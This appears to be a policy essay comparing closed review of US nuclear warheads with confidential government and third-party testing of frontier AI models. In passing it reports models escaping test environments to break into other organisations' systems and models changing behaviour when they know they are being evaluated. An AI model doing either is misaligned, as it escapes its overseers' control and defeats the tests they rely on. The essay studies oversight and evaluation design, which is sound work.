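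The testing era left a record, and JASON roughly estimated that about 2 per cent of tests surprised their planners. JASON also wanted the laboratories to put their failed and surprising tests into a searchable database and use it to train new designers. The published count of surprises that JASON proposed could draw on that database and give Congress a better track record to judge. Goldman thinks it reasonable to infer that people trained by proven experts are experts too. But the designers who proved themselves in tests have mostly retired, and the inference weakens as their students train the next generation without tests.

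### Criticism behind a fence

The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), asks what makes a scientific community's conclusions objective. She argues that data never determine a theory on their own, because scientists need background assumptions to decide what the data are evidence for. Scientists may not notice their own assumptions, so they need criticism from people who start from different ones.

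Longino requires a community to have public forums for criticism, change its beliefs in response to that criticism, and judge work by public standards. The community must also share intellectual authority equally enough that a consensus does not come from power or from shutting out dissenters, though untrained people need not have an equal say on every matter.

Weapon scientists meet some of these requirements among themselves. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how the national laboratories built a classified community with its own secret conferences, publications and committees. Criticism within this community can change minds, as when Los Alamos and Livermore settled some of their differences over plutonium. But Longino wants criticism from an open-ended range of viewpoints, with none arbitrarily excluded, and a clearance system excludes most physicists without first hearing their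 views.

Galison (2004), a historian of science, calls classification an "antiepistemology" in *Removing Knowledge*, because its purpose is to stop knowledge from spreading. He estimated that the classified world was five to ten times larger than the open literature in libraries. In 1979 the Energy Department released a sentence acknowledging that radiation from a fission explosive can ignite a separate fusion component, with a note that "Any elaboration of this statement will be classified." An outsider who reads that a warhead is reliable similarly gets a conclusion without the reasons for it.

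Galison also argues that secrecy wastes money on bad ideas. He thinks that projects such as a nuclear-powered aircraft and the X-ray laser, which took billions of dollars, could not have survived open international review. Insiders can find flaws in secret projects, as Los Alamos did with Livermore's X-ray laser, but their criticism saves money only if the people paying for the project hear it in time and act on it.

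Secret work can produce good science. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, point out that small, secretive teams in national security agencies conceived satellites, lithium-iodine batteries and the internet. But people could find out whether those inventions worked by using them, which nobody can do with a warhead. A closed process for certifying warheads therefore needs good critics even more than one for inventing things does.

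### Four conditions for relying on a closed process

Arguably, a closed process can give outsiders reason to trust its conclusions if its critics are competent enough to recognise a serious mistake, are independent enough to report it, and have full access to the evidence. The critics must also be able to make their objections heard outside the process. Such critics would probably find a serious mistake, and outsiders would probably learn of their objection. When outsiders hear no objection, they therefore have some reason to believe that there is no such mistake, even though they cannot see the evidence.

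All four conditions have to hold at once. Suppose that one warhead type in ten has a serious fault, that critics never raise false alarms, and that each condition holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Outsiders would then learn of 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of the faults, and hearing nothing would lower the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to 3.7 per cent. If critics could make themselves heard only 10 per cent of the time, and the other three conditions still held 90 per cent of the time, hearing nothing would lower the chance only to 9.3 per cent.

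No single reviewer of the US stockpile fully meets all four conditions, because those with their own weapon codes cannot publish and those who can publish depend on the laboratories to explain the evidence. Reviewers can make up for one another's weaknesses if those who find faults pass their objections to those who can publish them. GAO, for example, made public that the laboratory directors had disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate.

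Outsiders can benefit from knowing that an objection exists without knowing its technical content. The number of reviewers who rejected a director's conclusion would reveal nothing about how to build a warhead. Officials might still refuse to publish it, because an adversary could learn that American scientists doubted a weapon. They could give the number to a congressional committee in confidence, but citizens would then have to trust the committee.

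### Taking the conditions on trust

A senator cannot directly check most of what reviewers do, and usually has to rely on officials or other experts to say whether the four conditions hold. Hardwig anticipated this difficulty. A patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist still depends on experts, and on more of them than before. Durán and Formanek face a similar problem, because they require the methods that make a simulation reliable to be reliable themselves. They admit they cannot say where this chain of methods ends.

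Outsiders always have to trust someone, as the objection says, but some of the conditions are much easier to check than a warhead's performance. Anyone can find out who appoints and pays a reviewer. The law is public, so a senator can see that it requires red teams but only permits the reviews between laboratories. There is also public evidence of whether critics can be heard. The NNSA sent Congress JASON's 2019 letter but blanked out the 2026 summary, and a senator needs no physics to see that the first action made the process easier to rely on than the second.

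Reviewers' access is harder for outsiders to check, because they can't see which requests the laboratories refused. Congress could require every review to disclose the number of refusals. It can also choose the critics, as six of its members did in 1987 when they asked for Kidder by name.

Competence is the hardest condition for an outsider to judge. Someone outside a review team could test it by planting known errors in a simulated design and counting how many the team found. The result could be public, since the design need not resemble a real warhead. But the test would measure only how well reviewers find kinds of errors that are already known.

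Open science has an advantage that none of these measures can reproduce. People can trust astronomers without trusting any particular critic, because anyone with the training and a telescope can object, and rivals often have a reason to. In a closed process, outsiders depend on a few critics whom someone else has usually chosen.

### Weapons that never fail in public

Bad judgement about most technologies eventually shows up in use. If engineers wrongly certify a bridge, it may fall down. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the United States has not exploded one since 1992. A warhead type with a fatal flaw in its primary would have sat in its silo or submarine just as a sound one would. The 34 years without a visible failure are therefore no evidence that the nuclear explosive package works.

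The years without incident support some other claims. An accidental nuclear explosion would have been obvious, so the absence of one is evidence of safety. Flight tests and inspections can expose faults in the fuzes, electronics and other parts. But the objection applies to the claim that matters most for deterrence, that the warhead will explode with the required yield.

It also makes the critics harder to judge. Reviewers and directors who miss a flaw in a primary may never find out, so outsiders cannot use results to tell good reviewers from poor ones. The 90 per cent for competence in the calculation above is a guess, and no experience with complete warheads since 1992 can confirm or correct it. If the reviewers and designers share a misconception, nobody will object to it.

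Outsiders can still learn something from a closed process. Faults in a bridge can show up in use, but without nuclear tests, people have to report faults in a warhead's nuclear explosive package, so it matters more that critics can be heard. If there is public evidence that dissenters can make their objections known to outsiders, a senator who learns that the laboratory directors see no need for a nuclear test can reasonably believe that they know of no fault that requires one. The senator has much weaker grounds for believing any particular reliability figure, and almost none for believing that the scientists would have noticed a kind of fault that nobody has ever seen.

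## How frontier AI models are tested in confidence

Governments now test frontier AI models, the most capable general models of their time, and they keep much of the work as closed as warhead assessment. In the United States, the main document is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the government asks developers to let it examine their strongest models before release, mainly to test how well the models can hack into computer systems.

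### A classified test of hacking ability

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of a model's hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and CISA helps civilian agencies and essential services defend themselves.

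A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners". These are outside organisations that will receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A previous version of the order allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

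Under the order, the 30 days come before the model's release to the trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also explains. News reports often describe them as a review before public release, which may come later. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still comply with the order.

The NSA has the most power in this arrangement because it helps design the test and its director makes the final decision, either on where to set the threshold or on which models reach it. The order's wording, "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", follows a passage about choosing the threshold and could refer to either decision. Fortune (2026) appears to read it as the second. The director must consult the head of CISA, the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and, where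 appropriate, defence officials, all of whom work for the same administration. The order provides for no outside reviewer and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

There are good reasons to keep the test secret. Developers could train a model on questions they had seen, which would make its score meaningless, and a list of the attacks a model had carried out successfully could help criminals. But a developer that knows neither the questions nor the threshold can't tell on its own whether its model will qualify.

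The test also leaves out risks such as help with biological weapons and models deceiving their users. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security against threats like cyberattacks. The order doesn't set out what officials should do if a model is alarmingly good at hacking. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes CISA as "in tatters", because the administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

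### How voluntary the review is

The order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

The government can still keep a model off the market in other ways. In June it effectively withdrew Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before making them available again, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. A company that has seen a competitor lose its newest products may not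 feel free to refuse a review. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare article, describes the arrangement in its full title as a "de facto" licensing system.

The public doesn't know how many companies have joined. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

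### The unpublished framework

A separate document, the framework, sets out the rules for the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House said that officials had finished the framework by the deadline, but it would not reveal the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers and other observers had expected to read the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

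The next day officials reviewed the framework in Washington with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed people whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes on those meetings. By their account, a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer does not release it for others to download and run. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, conditions the framework does not clearly define. During the review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and keep detailed logs of who used it.

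These precautions protect the developer's property and make theft harder, but they don't help outsiders judge whether the tests are any good. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testers would then see nearly the same model the public will get, but the developer would have less time to fix any faults they found.

The largest gap is that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic had to, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open one. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

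Critics mostly accept secrecy for the benchmark but object to it for the framework. One told The Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Stan (2026) objects on commercial grounds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointing out that the big companies have read the rules, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the rules.

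Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. In early September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy was behind a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The headline refers to allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. Outsiders cannot confirm or dismiss these allegations without the document.

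The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) covered it in September and when Conner wrote about it in mid-October. Conner listed basic unanswered questions, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The centre that was told to stop publishing

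The Commerce Department tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its standards agency, NIST. Under early agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency and did not include every frontier developer.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the centre would test their models in classified environments. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which show what a model can do in cases where the ordinary version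 may refuse. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

A month later, on 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while they carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the models and how much the public sees.

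Two members of Congress, one from each party, wrote to the administration about the report. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's involvement but asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) argued that open findings help other researchers. It cited two evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, one to show that CAISI tells the public how Chinese models compare with American ones and the other to show that it warns businesses about security flaws. On 13 August, twelve days after the deadline for the framework, Representative Khanna (2026) was still asking the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports. Neither letter confirms the instruction, so the main evidence for it is still the Journal's unnamed sources.

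In July, NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Because the data is exclusive, developers cannot train on it, which is also an advantage of classified benchmarks.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order and an agreement with the AI industry. The order only directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, deals with safety. Leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Microsoft had attended the August briefing but did not sign.

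*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company first monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the problems it finds are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of independent board members receives reports from all the others.

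The accord covers more risks than the executive order does, including biological and chemical ones, but it keeps the checking largely within the companies. The outside auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to show their findings to the government or the public. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

Recent security failures explain its timing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar cases. Outsiders know about these incidents because the companies disclosed them. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also cites a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety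 warnings months before its models broke into other organisations' systems. An internal team can find a problem without having the power to make executives act on it. The board committee is supposed to fix this, and its success will depend on how independent its members are.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord tried to balance room for innovation with regulation, but his colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quote both in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* and observe that the companies were already taking, or had already promised to take, some of the steps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

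Trump also said he might appoint a board of about ten people to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility that Congress may one day turn its steps into law.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government's AI Security Institute also relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, because it has no legal power to demand a model. It publishes more than the NSA does. In late 2024 it and CAISI's predecessor released joint reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, describing the kinds of tasks they had set and how the models compared with earlier ones. The institute also releases its testing software, Inspect, for free, so other researchers can examine the method and use it on models they can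 access. It withholds some findings, since detailed results on hacking or biology could help people who want to do harm.

The two governments still work together. Khanna's letter cites a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by CAISI and the British institute. The evaluation found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. It is less clear how far American companies may share their own unreleased models with Britain. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the American framework.

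The European Commission, by contrast, has had the legal power since 2 August 2026 to enforce the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it may evaluate a model if the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the law, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

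The Commission therefore doesn't depend on a company's goodwill the way American and British testers do. But companies can release a model without its approval, so an evaluation may come after the public has begun to use the model. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, which limits what they can publish about the results.

### Tests of nuclear knowledge

In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that NNSA specialists had been testing since April of that year whether its Claude models would reveal sensitive information about making nuclear weapons. The work took place in a top-secret environment.

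An AI company can hardly do this testing alone. Its staff may not know which answers are correct, and the law on Restricted Data keeps them from looking up secret answers. Specialists who do know can't publish a transcript, because even marking an answer as right would confirm a secret to readers.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced one product of the partnership, a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects like nuclear power and medicine. Anthropic's engineers developed it using a list of warning signs that the agency was able to share with them. Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests.

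The public therefore has a figure for how well the filter sorts conversations. But neither the agency nor Anthropic has published what the models revealed to the specialists, or how much it would have helped someone trying to build a bomb, which was the question that prompted the work.

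## Whether confidential AI testing can earn similar credibility

Outsiders who trust the yearly judgement on the warheads do so largely because rival laboratories, red teams and named directors vouch for it. The government's new tests of AI models' hacking ability are also secret, but so far few comparable groups or officials vouch for their results.

| Feature | Warheads | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
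| Past predictions checked against outcomes | More than 1,000 nuclear tests, but no complete explosion since 1992 | Outcomes arrive within months, but officials publish no predictions to compare with them |
| Rival team with its own tools | Los Alamos and Livermore use separate codes | Several organisations test models, but one classified benchmark decides which models qualify for review |
| Regular signed judgement | Each laboratory director writes to the President every year | The NSA's director makes the final decision, with no duty to explain it to the public |
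| Red team | The law requires one at each laboratory | Testers attack the models, but the order gives nobody the job of attacking the testers' conclusions |
| Cleared outsiders | JASON, GAO and the National Academies | The order provides for none, though some companies admit outside evaluators |
| Published summaries | Some, at the NNSA's discretion | Some from evaluators and CAISI, but none from the classified benchmark |
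| Object that changes slowly | The same designs for decades | Developers replace models within months |

Several groups test the same models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to UPI (2026). Its published evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, presented its own results and drew on those the developer had reported. But these groups have no formal say in which models the government reviews before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the executive order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so that no qualified outsider can catch an error.

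### Full tests, as often as needed

AI testers can run the complete test, which weapon scientists have not been able to do since 1992. They can let a model try to break into a practice network repeatedly, each time at a tiny fraction of the cost of a nuclear explosion, whereas the Cold War programme averaged only about 15 tests per warhead type. If a model's safeguards withstand 3,000 independent attempts to get round them, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one such attempt in a thousand would succeed, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just below 0.05. That figure applies only to the kinds of attack the tester tried.

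Once a company releases a model, its users try things no tester thought of, and some failures become public. Officials could then compare the model's behaviour with what they had expected, as weapon designers did after each nuclear test.

But some of the most serious failures happen before release. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz points out that outsiders had no way to independently discover or verify the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. One of these incidents was at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught that incident because it arose much earlier in development.

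### Judgements that go out of date

Each warhead assessment that GAO studied took more than a year, but officials have a new AI model for at most 30 days. Their conclusions may not stay accurate for much longer than that, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold.

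The tests also become outdated. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that policymakers might soon have no clear way to predict what new models could do. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

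Weapon codes rest on equations for matter and radiation, some of which designers still have to calibrate. AI developers have no comparable theory for working out which skills a new model will have. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* explains that a model's performance also depends on the tools, instructions and extra training it gets, which makes current results hard to interpret and future ones hard to predict. AI testers can avoid part of this problem by testing each new model directly, whereas weapon scientists have to extrapolate from devices that exploded decades ago. But AI testers still have to extrapolate from the test to the outside world. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) asks for measurements that are consistent and hold up outside the test, rather than fixed benchmarks that soon become obsolete. AI testers also face a problem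 that weapon scientists don't, because joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of being evaluated affects how they behave.

Warhead margins are as secret as the NSA's threshold, but a warhead has to meet much the same military requirements every year, and the other laboratory knows them. With AI, outsiders can't tell whether officials set the threshold before seeing a model's score or adjusted it afterwards. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy also objects, in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), that smaller companies, researchers and journalists can't learn how consistently officials apply the threshold.

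### Arguments about secrecy

Secret questions are easier to defend than secret thresholds, because published questions can end up in a model's training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Government testers at NIST explain that, during a test, an AI agent with internet access can also find published solutions online, or find out how programmers fixed the real bug a question was based on. Hickok accepts that classification also stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

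Outsiders can't check a confidential test, which is its main drawback. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a paper that argues for a "sealed exam" for models, warns that closed benchmarks make it harder to understand why a score changed. Developers can still try many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Private questions also may not measure ability better in every subject. In a simulation of 13 benchmarks, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that making all the tests private narrowed the gap between scores and true ability on ten and widened it on three. The researchers' assumptions determined which three, so the simulation shows only that the problem can arise.

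Hickok contrasts the classified benchmark with drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials publish criteria and outsiders can eventually review the records. The comparison is weaker for the test questions, because developers could train a model on them if they were published, a problem drug trials don't have. It is stronger for the rules of the review, the number of models tested and the way officials resolve disagreements, because publishing these wouldn't inflate a model's score or help a criminal hack a computer.

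Developers have their own secrets to protect, above all the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Trask and colleagues tested a way for both developers and evaluators to keep their secrets. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, to a chip that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, each side checks a signed fingerprint of the software on the chip, and nothing runs until both have approved it. The evaluator receives only overall results. Their pilot used private questions from the AILuminate benchmark to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

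The method relies on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not conspiring. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators depended more than usual on the chipmaker. The method could reassure a developer and an evaluator who distrust each other, but it wouldn't help the public judge whether the test questions were good.

### Who could act as the second laboratory

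Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres are outside government but work mainly for the agencies that sponsor them, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They also already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners".

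Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable. A more serious objection is that the centres work for the same department as the NSA. They would have little reason to favour a developer, but they depend on their sponsor much as the weapons laboratories depend on the NNSA, and might hesitate to contradict it. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would create a new centre for the Commerce Department. That centre could disagree with the NSA at less risk to its own budget.

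Private evaluators depend on AI companies for access. In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company. They also want time limits on redactions, and funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering.

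OpenAI announced its first such arrangement in November, with Apollo, METR and two other groups. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. For example, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders can learn something about whether its reviewers had the access they needed, which they can rarely do with reviews of warheads.

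In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that these evaluators are independent, pointing out that many of the forum's 12 member organisations share funders and staff and have ties to the AI industry. Such links make it more likely that several evaluators will make the same mistake, but they have not stopped evaluators from criticising a company in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. A pooled fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes, could at least keep any one company from controlling an evaluator's income.

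### Regular reports and sealed predictions

The warhead laboratories must give a judgement every year, even when the news is bad. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends continuous assessment inside AI companies, with detailed public reports at least every three months. For tests before a model's release, *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that the auditor promise in advance to publish the results at launch. The company could not then suppress a bad score, but it would still choose which tests to run.

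Testers could also build the kind of record that weapon designers could no longer add to after 1992. Before a model's release, they would write down specific predictions, such as the share of a new set of hacking tasks it will solve, and publish a cryptographic hash of the document. A hash is a short code computed from the document, and changing even one letter gives a different code. When the testers released the predictions a few months later, outsiders could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had altered them.

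Reviewers could then check for overconfidence as they could with subcritical experiments, but much faster. Suppose CAISI had sealed five predictions with each of its first 40 evaluations, giving each prediction as a range it was 90 per cent sure would contain the result. It would now have 200 predictions. If they were independent, fewer than 170 results inside their ranges would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

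The testers would have to release every prediction by a fixed date, so that they couldn't reveal only the successes. They should also predict what a model can do rather than how much harm it will cause, because a correct warning might lead the developer to strengthen its safeguards and prevent the harm. Some predictions about hacking would be too sensitive to publish even months later, but a congressional committee could check those and publish how many were right.

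### What a second evaluator would add

METR's work at Anthropic this autumn is an example of a second opinion on a confidential judgement. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report, whose central estimate was just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

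Readers learned of a disagreement that was missing from the public report, but they cannot judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that the company had made redactions and that they mattered to its conclusions. METR relied heavily on Anthropic's data, so it was closer to JASON, which reviews the laboratories' evidence, than to Livermore, which runs its own calculations.

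An evaluator with its own tests could do more. Suppose the NSA gives a new model 50 secret hacking tasks and sets the threshold for review at ten. The model solves eight, so officials decide it doesn't qualify. A team at the Software Engineering Institute then writes 50 tasks without seeing the first set, and the model solves 20 of them. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap of 12 or more would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

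The two teams would have to find out why their scores differed. If the second team had given the model more time or better tools, criminals could do the same, and the model should probably qualify. If the second team had written easier tasks, the original decision might stand. Either way, officials would learn how much their decision depended on one team's choices, which they could not have learned from the NSA's score alone.

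If the second team's model had solved nine tasks instead, the agreement would be some reassurance that the first team had not made an unusual choice. It would be weaker evidence of the exact success rate. Eight successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 28 per cent, and the combined 17 out of 100 with about 11 to 26 per cent, so the model might still be above the threshold. The NSA could narrow that range just as well by writing more tasks itself, so the main reason to involve a second team is that it may make different choices.

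A second team would not help if officials had set the wrong threshold, because both teams would compare their scores with it. It also would not help if the developer changed the model after both teams had tested it, or if the danger lay outside hacking, in biology for example. And if the second result were also classified, citizens would have to take the government's word that the two teams agreed. But the teams could publish how many models they had both tested and how often they had disagreed, without revealing any tasks.
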